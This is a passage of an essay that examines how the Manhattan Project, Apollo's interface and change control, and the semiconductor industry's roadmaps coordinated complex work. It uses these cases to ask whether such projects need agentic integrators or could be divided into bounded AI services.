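Groves answered to the Military Policy Committee, a small group of scientists and officers chaired by Bush, with Conant as his alternate. Bush and Conant had most influence on the overall plan in 1942, when they and Groves chose to pursue several routes at once. Lenfle attributes the changes of 1944 mainly to Groves and Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer could reorganise Los Alamos, but he couldn't order a plant at Oak Ridge. Groves could order one, but he relied on scientists to tell him what a fission rate meant for a bomb. The knowledge and authority needed to change the plan were therefore divided between at least two people.

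Lenfle concludes that "a powerful management structure in charge of the entire project" was essential, because somebody had to understand how the alternatives were related and decide whether to stop or combine them. A single success can't prove that, and the extra fuel tubes are a partial counterexample. By Babcock's account, four DuPont employees settled the matter between themselves and the factory, and none of them directed the project. (In another version of the story, Greenewalt took the question to Groves.)

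The plutonium crisis is still strong evidence that the project needed agentic cognition. Nobody had prepared a response, and the leaders had to compare very different options by whether each would lead to a bomb in time, as Barnett and Gillen's argument about novel obstacles would predict. Someone who favours bounded services could reply that such decisions arose only a few times in three years, so people could make them while AI did everything else. That seems right for the overall plan, because the laboratory had 103 days between receiving Segrè's sample and abandoning the plutonium gun, and spent much of that time checking a measurement.

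The reply is much weaker for the work inside Los Alamos. Hawkins writes that the staff could not anticipate many of their problems until the work was well under way, and the succession of committees suggests how often they had to adjust. Sharing these decisions among committees meant that no one person had to make them all, but it didn't turn them into bounded subtasks. A member of the Cowpuncher Committee still had to judge, for example, whether a delay in the detonators mattered more than a delay in the explosives, which depended on when the bomb had to be ready.

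Spare capacity and parallel routes reduced the number of such judgements, but they were expensive. The project had almost unlimited money, and its leaders skipped the pilot stage to build full-scale plants. A project that can afford only one reactor design or one enrichment plant depends much more on somebody choosing correctly at the start or quickly noticing a wrong choice.

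## Apollo: fitting the parts together through interfaces and change control

The Manhattan Project kept several methods going until results showed which ones to rely on. NASA compared three ways of getting people to the Moon, chose one in 1962 and built only that one. After that, much of the difficulty was in getting thousands of firms to make parts that worked together.

President Kennedy announced the goal in May 1961, and astronauts first landed on the Moon in July 1969. NASA puts the cost at $24 billion (Dreier, in *A new accounting for Apollo*, arrives at $25.8 billion) and the number of supporting firms and universities at over 20,000. *The Program Management Concept* mentions only about 500 contractors, presumably because it leaves out most of their suppliers. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built one stage of the Saturn V rocket, and IBM supplied its instruments.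 Three NASA centres supervised most of the work. The Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston was responsible for the spacecraft, the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama for the rockets, and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida for the launches.

### Choosing a route to the Moon

In the first plan, *direct ascent*, one enormous rocket would send a spacecraft straight to the lunar surface, and the same craft would fly home. *Earth orbit rendezvous* would also land a large spacecraft, but astronauts would first assemble it in Earth orbit (The Planetary Society, *John Houbolt and the Lunar Orbit Rendezvous*). In *lunar orbit rendezvous*, a single rocket would send everything to the Moon, where the main craft would stay in orbit while a small lander took astronauts down to the surface and back (Hansen, 1995, *Enchanted Rendezvous*).

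The third plan saved a lot of weight. To change its speed by Δ*v*, a rocket whose exhaust leaves at speed *v* must start with *e* to the power Δ*v*/*v* times its final mass. Landing from lunar orbit and returning to it each require a speed change of roughly 2 kilometres per second, and the exhaust of a suitable engine leaves at about 3. Each tonne that makes the round trip therefore requires *e* to the power 4/3, or about 3.8, tonnes in lunar orbit, before counting engines and tanks. Leaving a five-tonne capsule in orbit saves about 14 tonnes there, and far more on the launch pad.

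John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia, campaigned for this plan. Critics worried that a crew that failed to meet the main craft in lunar orbit could not get home. According to Alessi's *Do we want to get to the Moon or not?*, Houbolt's committee set out the weight savings in a two-volume report on 31 October 1961. Opinions about the danger depended partly on who was asked. In a chapter also called *Enchanted Rendezvous*, one Langley engineer recalls that a layman would have thought the manoeuvre impossible that century, while another says his group never thought it very complicated.

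Lambright's *Managing America to the Moon* says that James Webb, NASA's head, let the argument run because he wanted the agency united behind the result. NASA soon dropped direct ascent because the rocket would take too long to develop, and eventually chose lunar orbit rendezvous because it saved weight. Kennedy's science adviser objected to the risk, but Kennedy backed Webb. By the time Webb formally told Kennedy of the choice on 10 December 1962, NASA had selected all the major spacecraft contractors (NASA 2023).

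Houbolt had no authority over Apollo, so the person who finds a good division need not run the project. But he needed a model of the whole mission, because an engineer who knew only about engines or capsules could not have worked out what leaving the capsule in orbit would save.

The choice of route led NASA to divide the spacecraft into three main parts. The command module carried the crew and brought them home, the service module held the main engine and supplies, and the lunar module made the landing. Each had a narrower job than a single craft would have had. The lunar module, for example, needed no heat shield, because it never returned to Earth. But the division also made the vehicles depend on each other in a new way, because they had to meet and dock a quarter of a million miles from Earth. NASA used its two-man Gemini flights to learn how to do this.

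NASA had divided some of the work before it chose the route. By the end of 1961, it had awarded contracts for the rocket stages, the main spacecraft and the guidance system. Lambright finds that these decisions made technical sense but also built political support in the regions that received the work. Houston, for instance, was home to the congressman who chaired the subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget.

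### Keeping the interfaces small

NASA used *interface control documents* to record what the designers of each part could assume about the others. According to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, these documents gave the design requirements at each interface and the limits within which the items on both sides had to work. They could include physical details, functions and operating procedures. Level A documents covered interfaces between two centres, such as the one between Houston's command module and Kennedy's mobile service structure, while level B documents covered interfaces within one centre. Over several years, joint panels placed hundreds of these documents in a repository at Marshall.

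A firm could build to such a document, and an inspector could check the result, without knowing much about the other side of the interface. But somebody first had to negotiate its requirements. On the crewed programmes, committees with members from each organisation did this, Johnson reports in *The Secret of Apollo*.

Engineers also tried to limit the connections between parts so that there was less to negotiate. George Low, who took over management of the spacecraft in April 1967, writes in *What Made Apollo a Success?* that only about 100 wires joined the rocket to the spacecraft, most of them for detecting emergencies. Kleinknecht, in *Design Principles Stressing Simplicity*, adds that only 36 wires joined the lunar module to the command and service module. Each function drew power from the module that performed it, which helped keep the number of wires down. For example, a relay in the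 rocket could fire the spacecraft's escape motor, but the electricity came from the spacecraft's own batteries.

As a result, Low writes, "a single man can fully understand this interface" and cope with a change on either side. He guesses that ten times as many wires would have required a hundred, or perhaps a thousand, times as many people. He doesn't explain the guess, but it is reasonable if the difficulty comes from wires affecting one another. Ten times as many wires form about 100 times as many pairs, as with Brooks's channels of communication, and about 1,000 times as many groups of three.

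Low was describing the connection between the rocket and the spacecraft, which is far simpler than either machine. Parts can also affect each other without being wired together. Johnson explains that vibration from a rocket's engines could break joints and electrical connections throughout the vehicle, so no specialist could deal with it alone. The weight of one part also affects the design of the rest. When engineers halved the planned nose cone of the Atlas missile from 7,000 to 3,500 pounds, the missile's required weight fell from 460,000 to 240,000 pounds, and it needed three engines instead of five. Each pound cut from the nose cone removed about 63 pounds overall. A manager can make weight a bounded requirement by giving every part a limit, but has to understand the whole vehicle well enough to set the limits.

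Europa, a rocket that several European governments were building during the Apollo years, had serious interface problems. When German and Italian engineers first connected their portions, the joining rings had different diameters. Johnson reports that every flight with more than one stage failed, all but one because of interface problems. ELDO, the organisation in charge, saw the problem within a year and set up a group to deal with it. But ELDO could not award contracts or direct the technical work, and its member states limited its access to the data it needed.

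The three main cases all succeeded, so the failed Europa rocket is a useful comparison. Its failure suggests that dividing a rocket among capable organisations is not enough if nobody can make them agree on the interfaces between the parts. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of authority, because ELDO's members also had rival national interests and shared too little information.

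### How NASA handled a change

The interface documents had to stay accurate while the designs changed. Low considered any change undesirable, because it invalidated earlier tests and might have effects well beyond those its designers had identified. But he accepted that changes were unavoidable in a programme that designed, tested and flew its hardware at the same time.

At Kennedy, a proposed interface requirement started with a panel of representatives from the centres concerned. Once they agreed on the technical details, the proposal went to one of three change boards, for the Saturn IB rocket, the Saturn V or the spacecraft. The board sent a "request for impact" around the centre to find out whether the proposal would cause trouble for anyone. It also asked what the modification would cost and when the operations and maintenance staff needed it. If the board was satisfied, it told the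 other centres to put the document into effect.

Answering one of these requests was close to a bounded subtask, because each department only had to report how a stated change would affect its own work. In Smith and Eppinger's terms, the board was filling in one column of the work transformation matrix at a time. The board could find links between parts without anyone knowing them all beforehand, as long as each department recognised the effects on its own work.

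By 1968 the procedure had created a backlog of unapproved interface documents large enough to worry NASA officials. Boeing investigated and found that the documents contained irrelevant material and that the complicated processing wasted time. Kennedy's staff overhauled the procedure and cleared the backlog before the first crewed Apollo flight that October.

In Houston, Low chaired the board that controlled the more significant changes to the spacecraft. Its other members included the directors of the centre's main technical divisions and the contractors' programme managers, but Low made the final decision on every change. Between June 1967 and July 1969 the board met 90 times, considered 1,697 changes and approved 1,341. The approval rate was high because reviewers had already filtered the proposals, passing on only those they thought essential for flight safety. The changes ranged from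 a new hatch to a small piece of plastic for an astronaut's ballpoint pen. Judging his own work, Low later wrote that he would alter few, if any, of the decisions.

Low made slightly more than two of these decisions a day for two years. If AI had sped up the project 30 times, the rate that Barnett and Gillen consider, he would have had to make one about every 11 minutes of a 12-hour day. Delegation could reduce the load, and separate panels already handled minor changes, crew procedures and computer programs. But Low valued the board because it brought the spacecraft's developers together with the people who would use it, and with specialists in safety, medicine and science. Dividing its work among many smaller boards would have lost some of that contact.

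### Direction from headquarters

NASA took many of these methods from the Air Force's missile programmes. A missile flies only once, so engineers could not test one prototype repeatedly before production, as they could with aircraft. To save time, the Air Force also developed all the parts of a missile at the same time. Many early missiles failed, and engineers responded with stricter testing and control of changes. Managers then required information on cost and schedule with every engineering change.

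Bernard Schriever, the general in charge of the first intercontinental missiles, considered copying the Manhattan Project's organisation but, Johnson reports, rejected it because the missiles were significantly more complicated than the atomic bomb. Schriever instead hired a separate company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to specialise in systems engineering and integration while others built the hardware.

George Mueller became head of NASA's Office of Manned Space Flight in September 1963. He recruited General Samuel Phillips, who had run the Air Force's Minuteman missile programme, to direct Apollo. NASA needed better control of costs. The capsule contract for Project Mercury, NASA's first crewed programme, had grown from about $19 million to $143 million, according to DVIDS. In May 1964 Phillips issued a manual that required every centre to have a change board. NASA's *ASK Bookshelf* (2013) quotes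 Johnson as saying that Mueller "forced" Houston and Marshall to adopt stronger project management and systems engineering.

The centres did not all welcome the new methods. Houston's director had heard that controlling changes would take one extra person for every member of the manufacturing team, according to *The Secret of Apollo (review)*. Phillips's staff replied that Minuteman had needed only one for every hundred. Kennedy had trouble applying the scheme to work already under way and did not announce plans to adopt it until September 1965.

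Headquarters also hired its own contractors so that it had enough technical knowledge to question the centres and the large manufacturers. Bellcomm, which AT&T set up for the purpose, did systems engineering, studying how the rocket, spacecraft and mission would work together. General Electric had a harder time when it tried to take part in integration in 1962. American Spacecraft's *Command Modules and Program Changes* describes officials' complaints that people at NASA didn't understand the company's role. Boeing and Chrysler, the main Saturn contractors, did not want General Electric's engineers turning up unannounced.

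People who check other people's work may need to be able to do it themselves. Engineers at Marshall took apart each Saturn V second stage that North American delivered, which almost stopped production. Webb told them to trust American industry, until one engineer produced a rag and said they had found it in the hardware. Webb and the engineers compromised by reserving 10 per cent of NASA's funding to maintain expertise inside the agency, partly so that it could check its contractors' work.

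Mueller's best-known decision, which Webb supported, was *all-up testing*, which meant flying all of the Saturn V's components together on the first launch. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun and his team at Marshall wanted to test the components gradually over several flights. They had good engineering reasons, since gradual testing makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. Mueller was also weighing the deadline, which no one could take into account by testing a single stage.

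The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly in November 1967. The second, Apollo 6, suffered major failures because its propulsion and the adapter that held the spacecraft had defects that hadn't been apparent on the first flight. Low later thought the repeat flight had been very important. All-up testing saved time, but the first success led NASA to think the rocket was better than it was.

### The Apollo 1 fire

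On 27 January 1967, a fire in an Apollo spacecraft killed the three astronauts inside during a test on the launch pad. Webb persuaded President Johnson to let NASA investigate itself. According to Lambright, the review board's report blamed NASA and North American, which had built the spacecraft, for shoddy engineering and carelessness. An exposed wire had most likely started the fire. The cabin was filled with pure oxygen and contained many highly combustible materials, so nobody could stop the fire once it began, and the hatch made escape more difficult.

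These hazards made one another worse. A spark is less dangerous in ordinary air with little nearby to burn, and a slow hatch matters less if a fire spreads slowly. The oxygen touched everything in the cabin, including parts with no other connection to each other. The electrical, cabin and hatch designers could each have met a reasonable standard for their own part and still produced a dangerous spacecraft, though the board found that some of the work was poor. As with the uranium in adjoining storerooms at Oak Ridge, no one could tell how dangerous the combination was by inspecting one part.

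A support contractor had noticed the danger and warned Joseph Shea, who managed the spacecraft in Houston, but NASA did not heed the warning. Phillips had given another warning in 1965, in a report that sharply criticised North American's work. The criticism became milder as it passed through Mueller and Robert Seamans, NASA's general manager, and Webb didn't know the report existed. Simon's summaries are useful only if they keep the important information, and in this case Apollo's chain of command had removed it.

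Webb replaced Shea with Low and made North American replace the manager of its space work. He appointed a second senior manager to work alongside Seamans, and hired Boeing to supervise how North American's products fitted with other contractors'. Low made Kenneth Kleinknecht responsible for Houston's changes after the accident, according to a chronology on Apollo Explorer. Engineers changed the materials, the cabin atmosphere and the spacesuits, and designed a hatch that one astronaut could open in under ten seconds.

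In American Spacecraft's *The Spaceships*, Low recalls wondering, as he took over, what other flaws "lurked" in the two spacecraft's "complexity". He writes that by the Apollo 11 launch, 27 months later, he knew and understood both. If so, one person could understand two very complex machines in fair detail, though hardly every component. He knew less about the rockets and launch operations, which other centres managed.

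### The judgements left to managers

Much of Apollo's integration did become procedure. Before NASA installed components, engineers tested them under vibration and changes of temperature. Low reports that 5 per cent failed the vibration test and 10.3 per cent failed the temperature test, although all of them were otherwise ready for installation. A technician could run those tests and recognise a failure without knowing where the spacecraft was going. Engineers then tested groups of components and finally the whole spacecraft, which let them find many conflicts that the designers had not foreseen.

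These tests could not cover some combinations. To leave the Moon, the lunar module had to fire explosive bolts, cut the connections to its lower half and start its ascent engine, all at the same time. *Lessons from the Lunar Module Program* (Erickson, 2022) notes that engineers could test these actions separately on Earth but not together. Someone had to decide whether the separate results were good enough to risk two astronauts' lives.

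Managers also made decisions that involved more than one component. In July 1967 Low examined how much oxygen the lunar module could carry, and recommended that headquarters accept his decision to leave both astronauts' life-support backpacks on the Moon. The designer of a backpack or an oxygen tank could provide figures for this decision, but would have needed the plan for the whole landing to make it.

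The largest change of plan came in August 1968, when Low proposed sending the next crew around the Moon without the lunar module. The module was behind schedule, and waiting for it might have made NASA miss its deadline. Low knew that tests of the command and service module had gone well, and that data from robotic probes had revealed unexpected problems with navigation near the Moon, which an early flight could help solve. NASA also had evidence that the Soviet Union might be preparing a similar flight. A procedure for reviewing hardware changes probably could not have combined these facts into a new mission.

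Low couldn't make this decision alone. Von Braun, the director in Houston and Webb's deputy agreed with him. Webb was abroad and at first inclined to refuse, because he feared that Apollo would lose its public support if there was another accident. He later approved the planning, and NASA confirmed the decision after Apollo 7 flew successfully in October. Apollo 8 circled the Moon that December.

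Its commander, Frank Borman, told an audience almost 50 years later that great endeavours depend on one person, and that in Apollo's case it was Low, as Smithsonian Magazine reports. Low did combine facts from across the programme, but he relied on Marshall's knowledge of the rocket and Webb's knowledge of Congress. Apollo seems to have had several people with broad, overlapping knowledge of the project rather than one who understood all of it. They still had to meet, and American Spacecraft's *Apollo Integration* attributes Apollo's success partly to a lieutenant colonel and an engineer sitting down to solve a problem, and to someone having got them "into the same room".

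## Semiconductor roadmaps: coordination without a single planner

NASA paid Apollo's contractors, so its managers could settle disputes between them. No one has that authority over chipmakers. They compete with one another, buy machines and chemicals from many suppliers, and keep their best methods secret. Yet for about half a century they released a new generation of chips every two or three years, each fitting roughly twice as many transistors into the same area as the last.

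Chipmakers build a chip in dozens of layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. Most layers require *lithography*, in which a machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a coating called *resist*. The resist changes chemically where the light hits it. One firm may make the machine, another the mask, a third the resist and a fourth the instruments that check the result. A new generation of chips usually requires improvements in all four at about the same time.

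### From an observation to a schedule

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. Chipmakers could use Moore's forecast to guess what their rivals would soon sell, and they planned to match it. Gargini (2023), in *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues*, recalls that the schedule for DRAM, the most common kind of memory chip, became completely predictable, with four times as many bits per chip every three years. Paolo Gargini has firsthand knowledge of this history, but he isn't a neutral witness. He chaired the industry's roadmap while he was Intel's director of technology strategy, as McLellan (2017) notes in *The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors*.

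By 1985 Japanese firms made 92 per cent of the DRAM sold in the United States. In 1987 the American government and 14 chipmakers founded SEMATECH, a research consortium, and each side put in $100 million a year. The members were supposed to contribute their manufacturing processes, but Gargini says that no company really wanted to give away its secrets, and the consortium stalled. Redirecting the money to American makers of chipmaking equipment took about three years. By the mid-1990s those firms had about as much of the market as their Japanese rivals. The chipmakers evidently found it easier to agree on what they needed from suppliers than to tell each other how they made chips.

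The American semiconductor industry decided to write a joint roadmap in 1991, according to a history by the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS). The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) describes the result as the work of hundreds of scientists and engineers from universities, industry and government. Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The ITRS ended in 2015, and the IRDS replaced it in 2016 under the engineering association IEEE.

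The IRDS published an update in 2025, but it has competition. In *New Roadmap for Microelectronics*, Refai-Ahmed, Zhirnov and colleagues (2024) write that the end of the ITRS "left a void" and led to years of disjointed efforts. They are promoting a rival, the Microelectronics and Advanced Packaging Technologies (MAPT) Roadmap, which Victor Zhirnov directs. Its second edition came out in 2025 with American government funding and contributions from over 370 experts, according to Semiconductor Research Corporation's *SRC Releases MAPT Roadmap 2.0*. Imec, a Belgian research centre that works with most of the large chipmakers, published a roadmap in 2026 that runs to 2038.

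The void may be exaggerated, since Gargini (2025), in *IRDS Industry Cooperation Update*, counts 54,101 downloads of the IRDS in 2023. But downloads don't show that firms still plan around it. Firms may also need a common schedule less than they did. *Patterning roadmap* (2017) explains that the original roadmap served many chipmakers and suppliers, whereas three companies now dominate the most advanced logic chips, and a supplier can ask them what they want.

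### How a target becomes a number for each supplier

A roadmap starts with a target for the finished chip. The National Academies' *International Technology Roadmaps* reproduces the first American one, in which a DRAM chip goes from 16 million bits in 1992 to 64 million in 1995. Over those three years the smallest features shrink from 0.5 to 0.35 micrometres, so about twice as many fit in a given area, and the chip becomes about 1.5 times as large. Together these changes provide about three times as many bits, so a more compact design has to provide the remaining factor of 1.3.

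Working groups then derive what each part of manufacturing must achieve. The contents pages of the Semiconductor Industry Association's *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997) list groups for subjects such as lithography, wiring and packaging, along with "crosscut" groups for matters affecting all of them, such as measurement and defects. According to the IRDS's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition Lithography* (2020), the lithography group derived its requirements from another team's projection of which devices chipmakers would build. It then polled its members, who came from chipmakers, suppliers and research institutes, on the possible methods and when each would be ready.

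For logic chips, the most important row in the resulting table is the half-pitch, half the distance from one of the finest wires to the next. The last column below shows whether the group thought in 2020 that manufacturers knew how to print wires that fine.

| Year | Half-pitch (nm) | Alignment error between layers (nm) | Variation in wire width (nm) | Known method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18 | 3.6 | 2.7 | Yes |
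| 2020 | 15 | 3.0 | 2.3 | Yes |
| 2022 | 12 | 2.4 | 1.8 | Yes |
| 2025 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2028 | 8 | 1.6 | 1.2 | No |
| 2031 | 8 | 1.6 | 1.2 | No |
| 2034 | 8 | 1.6 | 1.2 | No |

The other figures follow from the half-pitch. The alignment error is always a fifth of it, and the variation in width is always 15 per cent. A firm that makes alignment systems can therefore see it must reduce errors to 2 nanometres by 2025. It can work towards that number, and a customer can test the result, without either knowing what the chips are for. This is very close to a bounded subtask, except that the firm must set its own budget.

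The row also shows the old trend weakening. Halving the half-pitch fits four times as many wires into the same area, so going from 18 to 8 nanometres in ten years multiplies density by (18/8)², or about 5. Doubling every two years would multiply it by 32. After 2028 the wires stop shrinking, and the group expected further gains to come from stacking devices vertically.

*International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2005 Edition Lithography* used colours to divide its requirements into four categories: those for which manufacturers already had solutions and were improving them, those with known solutions, those with interim solutions, and those with no known solution. Engineers called a requirement in the last category a "red brick". Kahng's *ITRS-2001 Overview* also defines a red brick as anything that requires billions of dollars of research and development.

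Universities, consortia and firms read the tables and chose what to work on, without anyone assigning them the red bricks. Gargini says that researchers use the part of the roadmap that looks 10 to 15 years ahead, consortia the part 5 to 10 years ahead, and developers the next five years.

### Why firms met dates that nobody could enforce

A new resist is of little use until the matching masks, machines and instruments are ready. Suppose a firm can develop one for $100 million, and will earn $300 million from it if four other suppliers also deliver on time, but nothing otherwise. If the firm thinks each supplier has an independent 70 per cent chance of delivering on time, the chance that all four will is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. Its expected income is then only $72 million, so it shouldn't invest. If it raises its estimate to 90 per cent each, the chance that all four deliver rises to 66 per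 cent and the expected income to $197 million, which makes the investment worthwhile.

The other four suppliers face the same calculation. A published date can bring about the result it predicts if it makes all of them more confident, and the industry can miss a date simply because suppliers doubt it. Suppliers had some reason to trust the roadmap, because their customers had helped write it and the industry had kept to the trend before.

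This arrangement also let firms keep their internal details hidden, like Parnas's modules. Moore used to tell Intel's engineers to "Write it on Silicon not on paper", and a roadmap required firms to reveal no more than a performance figure and a date.

Firms were also free to depart from the schedule. The first American roadmap projected features of 0.10 micrometres in 2007, but by 2005 the ITRS projected that memory chips would reach 0.065 micrometres in 2007. Firms that knew their rivals' targets presumably had good reason to reach them sooner. In a more recent roadmap, imec introduces the next type of lithography machine with a generation of chips expected in 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* points out that this matches Intel's plans but not those of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker.

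How much of the industry's progress the roadmaps caused is hard to say, because the trend began more than 25 years before the first one. *Technological innovation in the semiconductor industry* (Schaller, 2001) treats the roadmap as one important element of a broader industrial arrangement. That claim is more modest than Gargini's, and I think it is safer. Whether firms took their dates from a roadmap or from Moore's forecast matters little for the question of planning, since no one was in command in either case.

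### Gaps that a table could not close

A transistor's gate controls the current beneath it through a thin layer of insulator, which chipmakers made thinner with each generation. In 1971 Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology calculated that a layer about 5 nanometres thick would leak too much current for many uses. By 1991 Moore was asking what the industry would do about the leakage, but Gargini says nobody was willing to act. The ITRS set out the problem after 1998, and governments paid for more research.

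Some of the ideas that solved the problem were already in the scientific literature. But SEMATECH unexpectedly declined to build prototypes. Imec built them instead, and gates with a new insulator went into production in 2007. The industry had known about the problem for decades and had described it in a roadmap for several years, but it still needed an organisation that would choose to spend money on a device that might not work.

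The working groups adjusted the plan when an assumption failed. In 2005 the ITRS lithography group reported that the tolerance for the width of a processor's gates had become harder to meet, and that the roadmap now allowed 12 per cent instead of 10. Other requirements became much stricter. For the 70-nanometre generation, the 1997 roadmap required mask makers to control the width of isolated lines to within 9 nanometres. By 2005 the requirement was 2.6, and masks made to the 1997 figure would have been unusable. Chipmakers had shrunk their gates faster than planned, and their methods of getting finer patterns from the same light magnified any errors in the mask.

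Regular revisions could cope with this much coupling because the architecture changed slowly. For decades chipmakers used broadly similar transistors and the same sequence of steps, so a supplier of resist could be fairly sure that the next generation would need it. The industry had inherited a division of labour from firms that were already specialised, so it didn't have to work out a new one for each generation.

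The proposed move to larger wafers would have disrupted many of these firms at once. In the 2005 table, wafers were to grow from 300 to 450 millimetres across in 2012. A factory would have needed new versions of most of its machines, and each supplier would have had to spend heavily before knowing whether the others would do the same. The Dutch company ASML, the largest maker of lithography machines, suspended its work on the larger size in 2013 because its customers hadn't committed to a date. Chipmakers still use 300-millimetre wafers.

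### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

The change from visible and ultraviolet light to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) is a harder test, because the industry wanted it badly and eventually got it. The smallest half-pitch a lithography machine can print in one exposure is

*R* = *k*₁*λ* / NA,

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus, and *k*₁ depends on the resist and the rest of the process. The best machines of the late 2000s used light of 193 nanometres and had an NA of 1.35. With a *k*₁ of 0.3, they could print a half-pitch of about 43 nanometres. EUV has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so even with an NA of only 0.33 the limit falls to about 12.

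Every material absorbs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light strongly, so EUV lithography machines have to use mirrors instead of lenses, and much of the light is lost on the way to the wafer. In 1997 Intel and other American chipmakers formed a consortium called EUV LLC, which paid three national laboratories to develop the technology. ASML joined the work in 1999, and the laboratories had a prototype by 2001.

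The industry's roadmaps included EUV as one of several candidates from 2001 onwards. A correction to *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2003) restored it to a list of options that also included two kinds of electron beam and light of 157 nanometres. Of the methods on that list, only EUV and immersion lithography, which puts a liquid between the lens and the wafer, became standard in the production of advanced chips. The industry had in effect repeated Groves's strategy of pursuing several approaches in parallel, though no single planner chose them.

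In 2005 the ITRS group expected manufacturers to start using EUV at a half-pitch of 32 nanometres, scheduled for 2013, or possibly at 45 nanometres, scheduled for 2010. Samsung and TSMC began volume production with it in 2018 and 2019, at least five years late. Until then, chipmakers used the older light and split each fine pattern between two or more masks. This was slow and expensive, but it kept the schedule going without EUV, which had been one of its main assumptions.

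The 2005 chapter listed what EUV still lacked: a light source of more than 115 watts, mirrors accurate to a tenth of a nanometre, masks with almost no defects, and a resist that responded to less than 10 millijoules of light per square centimetre. Each item looks like a bounded subtask with a target for suppliers, but the targets depended on one another. Light arrives as separate photons, and a very small hole receives so few that random differences can spoil it. One remedy is a less sensitive resist, which needs more light. By 2020 the IRDS group assumed a dose of 36 millijoules per square centimetre.

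The time needed to expose a wafer is roughly proportional to the dose divided by the power of the source. If nothing else changed, exposing wafers at the same speed with a dose of 36 instead of 10 would require about 410 watts instead of 115. A supplier could have met the target for the light source and still left the chipmakers with a machine that was too slow. Somebody had to decide whether to ask for a brighter source, better mirrors or a more sensitive resist, and to decide again whenever one fell short.

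ASML did most of this. It bought mirrors from the German firm Zeiss and a light source from the American firm Cymer. The light source used a powerful laser from the German firm Trumpf to vaporise tiny drops of molten tin. It was a major cause of delay, and ASML bought Cymer in 2013. In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung had together bought 23 per cent of ASML and promised €1.38 billion for its research. A target date in the roadmap was apparently no longer enough to persuade one supplier to bear the cost and risk alone, so its customers shared them.

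This suggests that EUV did need a systems integrator to supply what the roadmap could not. Nikon and Canon, ASML's Japanese rivals, had long experience making lithography machines and access to the same roadmap, but neither brought an EUV machine into volume production. They may have failed for lack of money rather than integration. But the contrast fits a 1990 study of lithography equipment makers, in which Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark found that established firms struggled when the relationships between a machine's parts changed.

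ASML was still far from a unified planner for the chip industry, since it didn't choose transistor designs or decide when chipmakers would adopt its machine. Intel, which had helped start the research consortium and was the largest of the three investors, didn't use EUV in volume production until 2023. The industry needed someone to understand one complicated machine as a whole, and otherwise managed with much looser coordination.

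### The effort needed to stay on the trend

The semiconductor industry needed more and more research to keep chip density growing steadily, so the steady growth does not show that it only had to follow a known path. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling density every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper measures the effective number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Because density kept growing at about 35 per cent a year while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by the same factor, or about 7 per cent a year.

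The estimate doesn't measure how much of this research was bounded, though some of it must have been, since a larger industry can afford to test more materials and settings. It does show that setting the target took less work than meeting it. Extending a line on a roadmap's graph by another three years could take a few meetings, but firms then had to find a growing number of people to meet the new target.

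The semiconductor case therefore supports Drexler more strongly than the Manhattan Project or Apollo does on one point, because it shows that competing firms can divide up and repeatedly revise an enormous technical effort without anyone in charge of it. But the firms had advantages that a new kind of project would lack. Everyone knew what a better chip was, sales of each generation funded the next, and a firm that fell a year behind could usually still sell its products. The firms were also extending an existing trend, which a crash programme to build something for the first time could not do.

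### Firms as long-horizon planners

The main objection is that the firms themselves were planners. The industry had no single planner, but Intel, TSMC and ASML each had executives who pursued a long-term goal, kept a model of their business and changed course when something failed. In Gargini's account, Intel gave up on DRAM after 1985, staked its future on microprocessors and decided in 1989 to speed up its whole product cycle. By 2003 a new factory cost more than $2 billion. Andy Grove, who ran Intel for much of this period, compared the business to a successful gambler who bets all his winnings on the next round.

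The roadmap was partly a product of this planning. Its working groups consisted largely of people whose employers had their own plans, and its chairman was in charge of Intel's technology strategy. When those experts voted on which method would be ready in 2013, they drew on what their companies intended to do. Without those companies, it isn't clear who would have filled in the roadmap's tables.

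Drexler could answer that no firm's plan covered the whole industry, and that he recommends limiting each planner's scope in this way. If one company had pursued a dangerous goal, its rivals and customers could have refused to cooperate. That is a real safeguard, but it comes from dividing power between agents, and each would still need to be trusted or restrained. Dividing power this way doesn't show that bounded services could have done the same work.

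Once the resist supplier in the earlier example has committed its $100 million, it can divide the chemistry into many small jobs, each with a test. But before committing the money, it has to judge whether four other companies will deliver several years from now, and decide what it will do if one of them doesn't.

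## Whether integration needs one mind that understands the whole

Los Alamos, NASA and ASML all had to make separately produced parts work together, and in each case somebody knew a good deal about how the parts affected one another. Some writers on AI argue that integration always requires such a person, and that the work is agentic because the integrator has to find another way to make the whole work whenever two parts conflict. If they are right, dividing up the rest of the labour gives the services view little support, because the project still needs a general agent to integrate the parts.

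### Scarce interfaces

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* that good interfaces are rare and valuable. By interface he means anything that translates between two structures that don't match. One of his examples is the design writer Don Norman's refrigerator, which had separate controls for the freezer and the fresh food but only one cooling unit and one thermostat. One control set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so turning either one changed both temperatures. If a manager had put a different person in charge of each compartment, with a dial, a thermometer and a target temperature, the two tasks would have looked separate, but neither person could have completed theirs alone.

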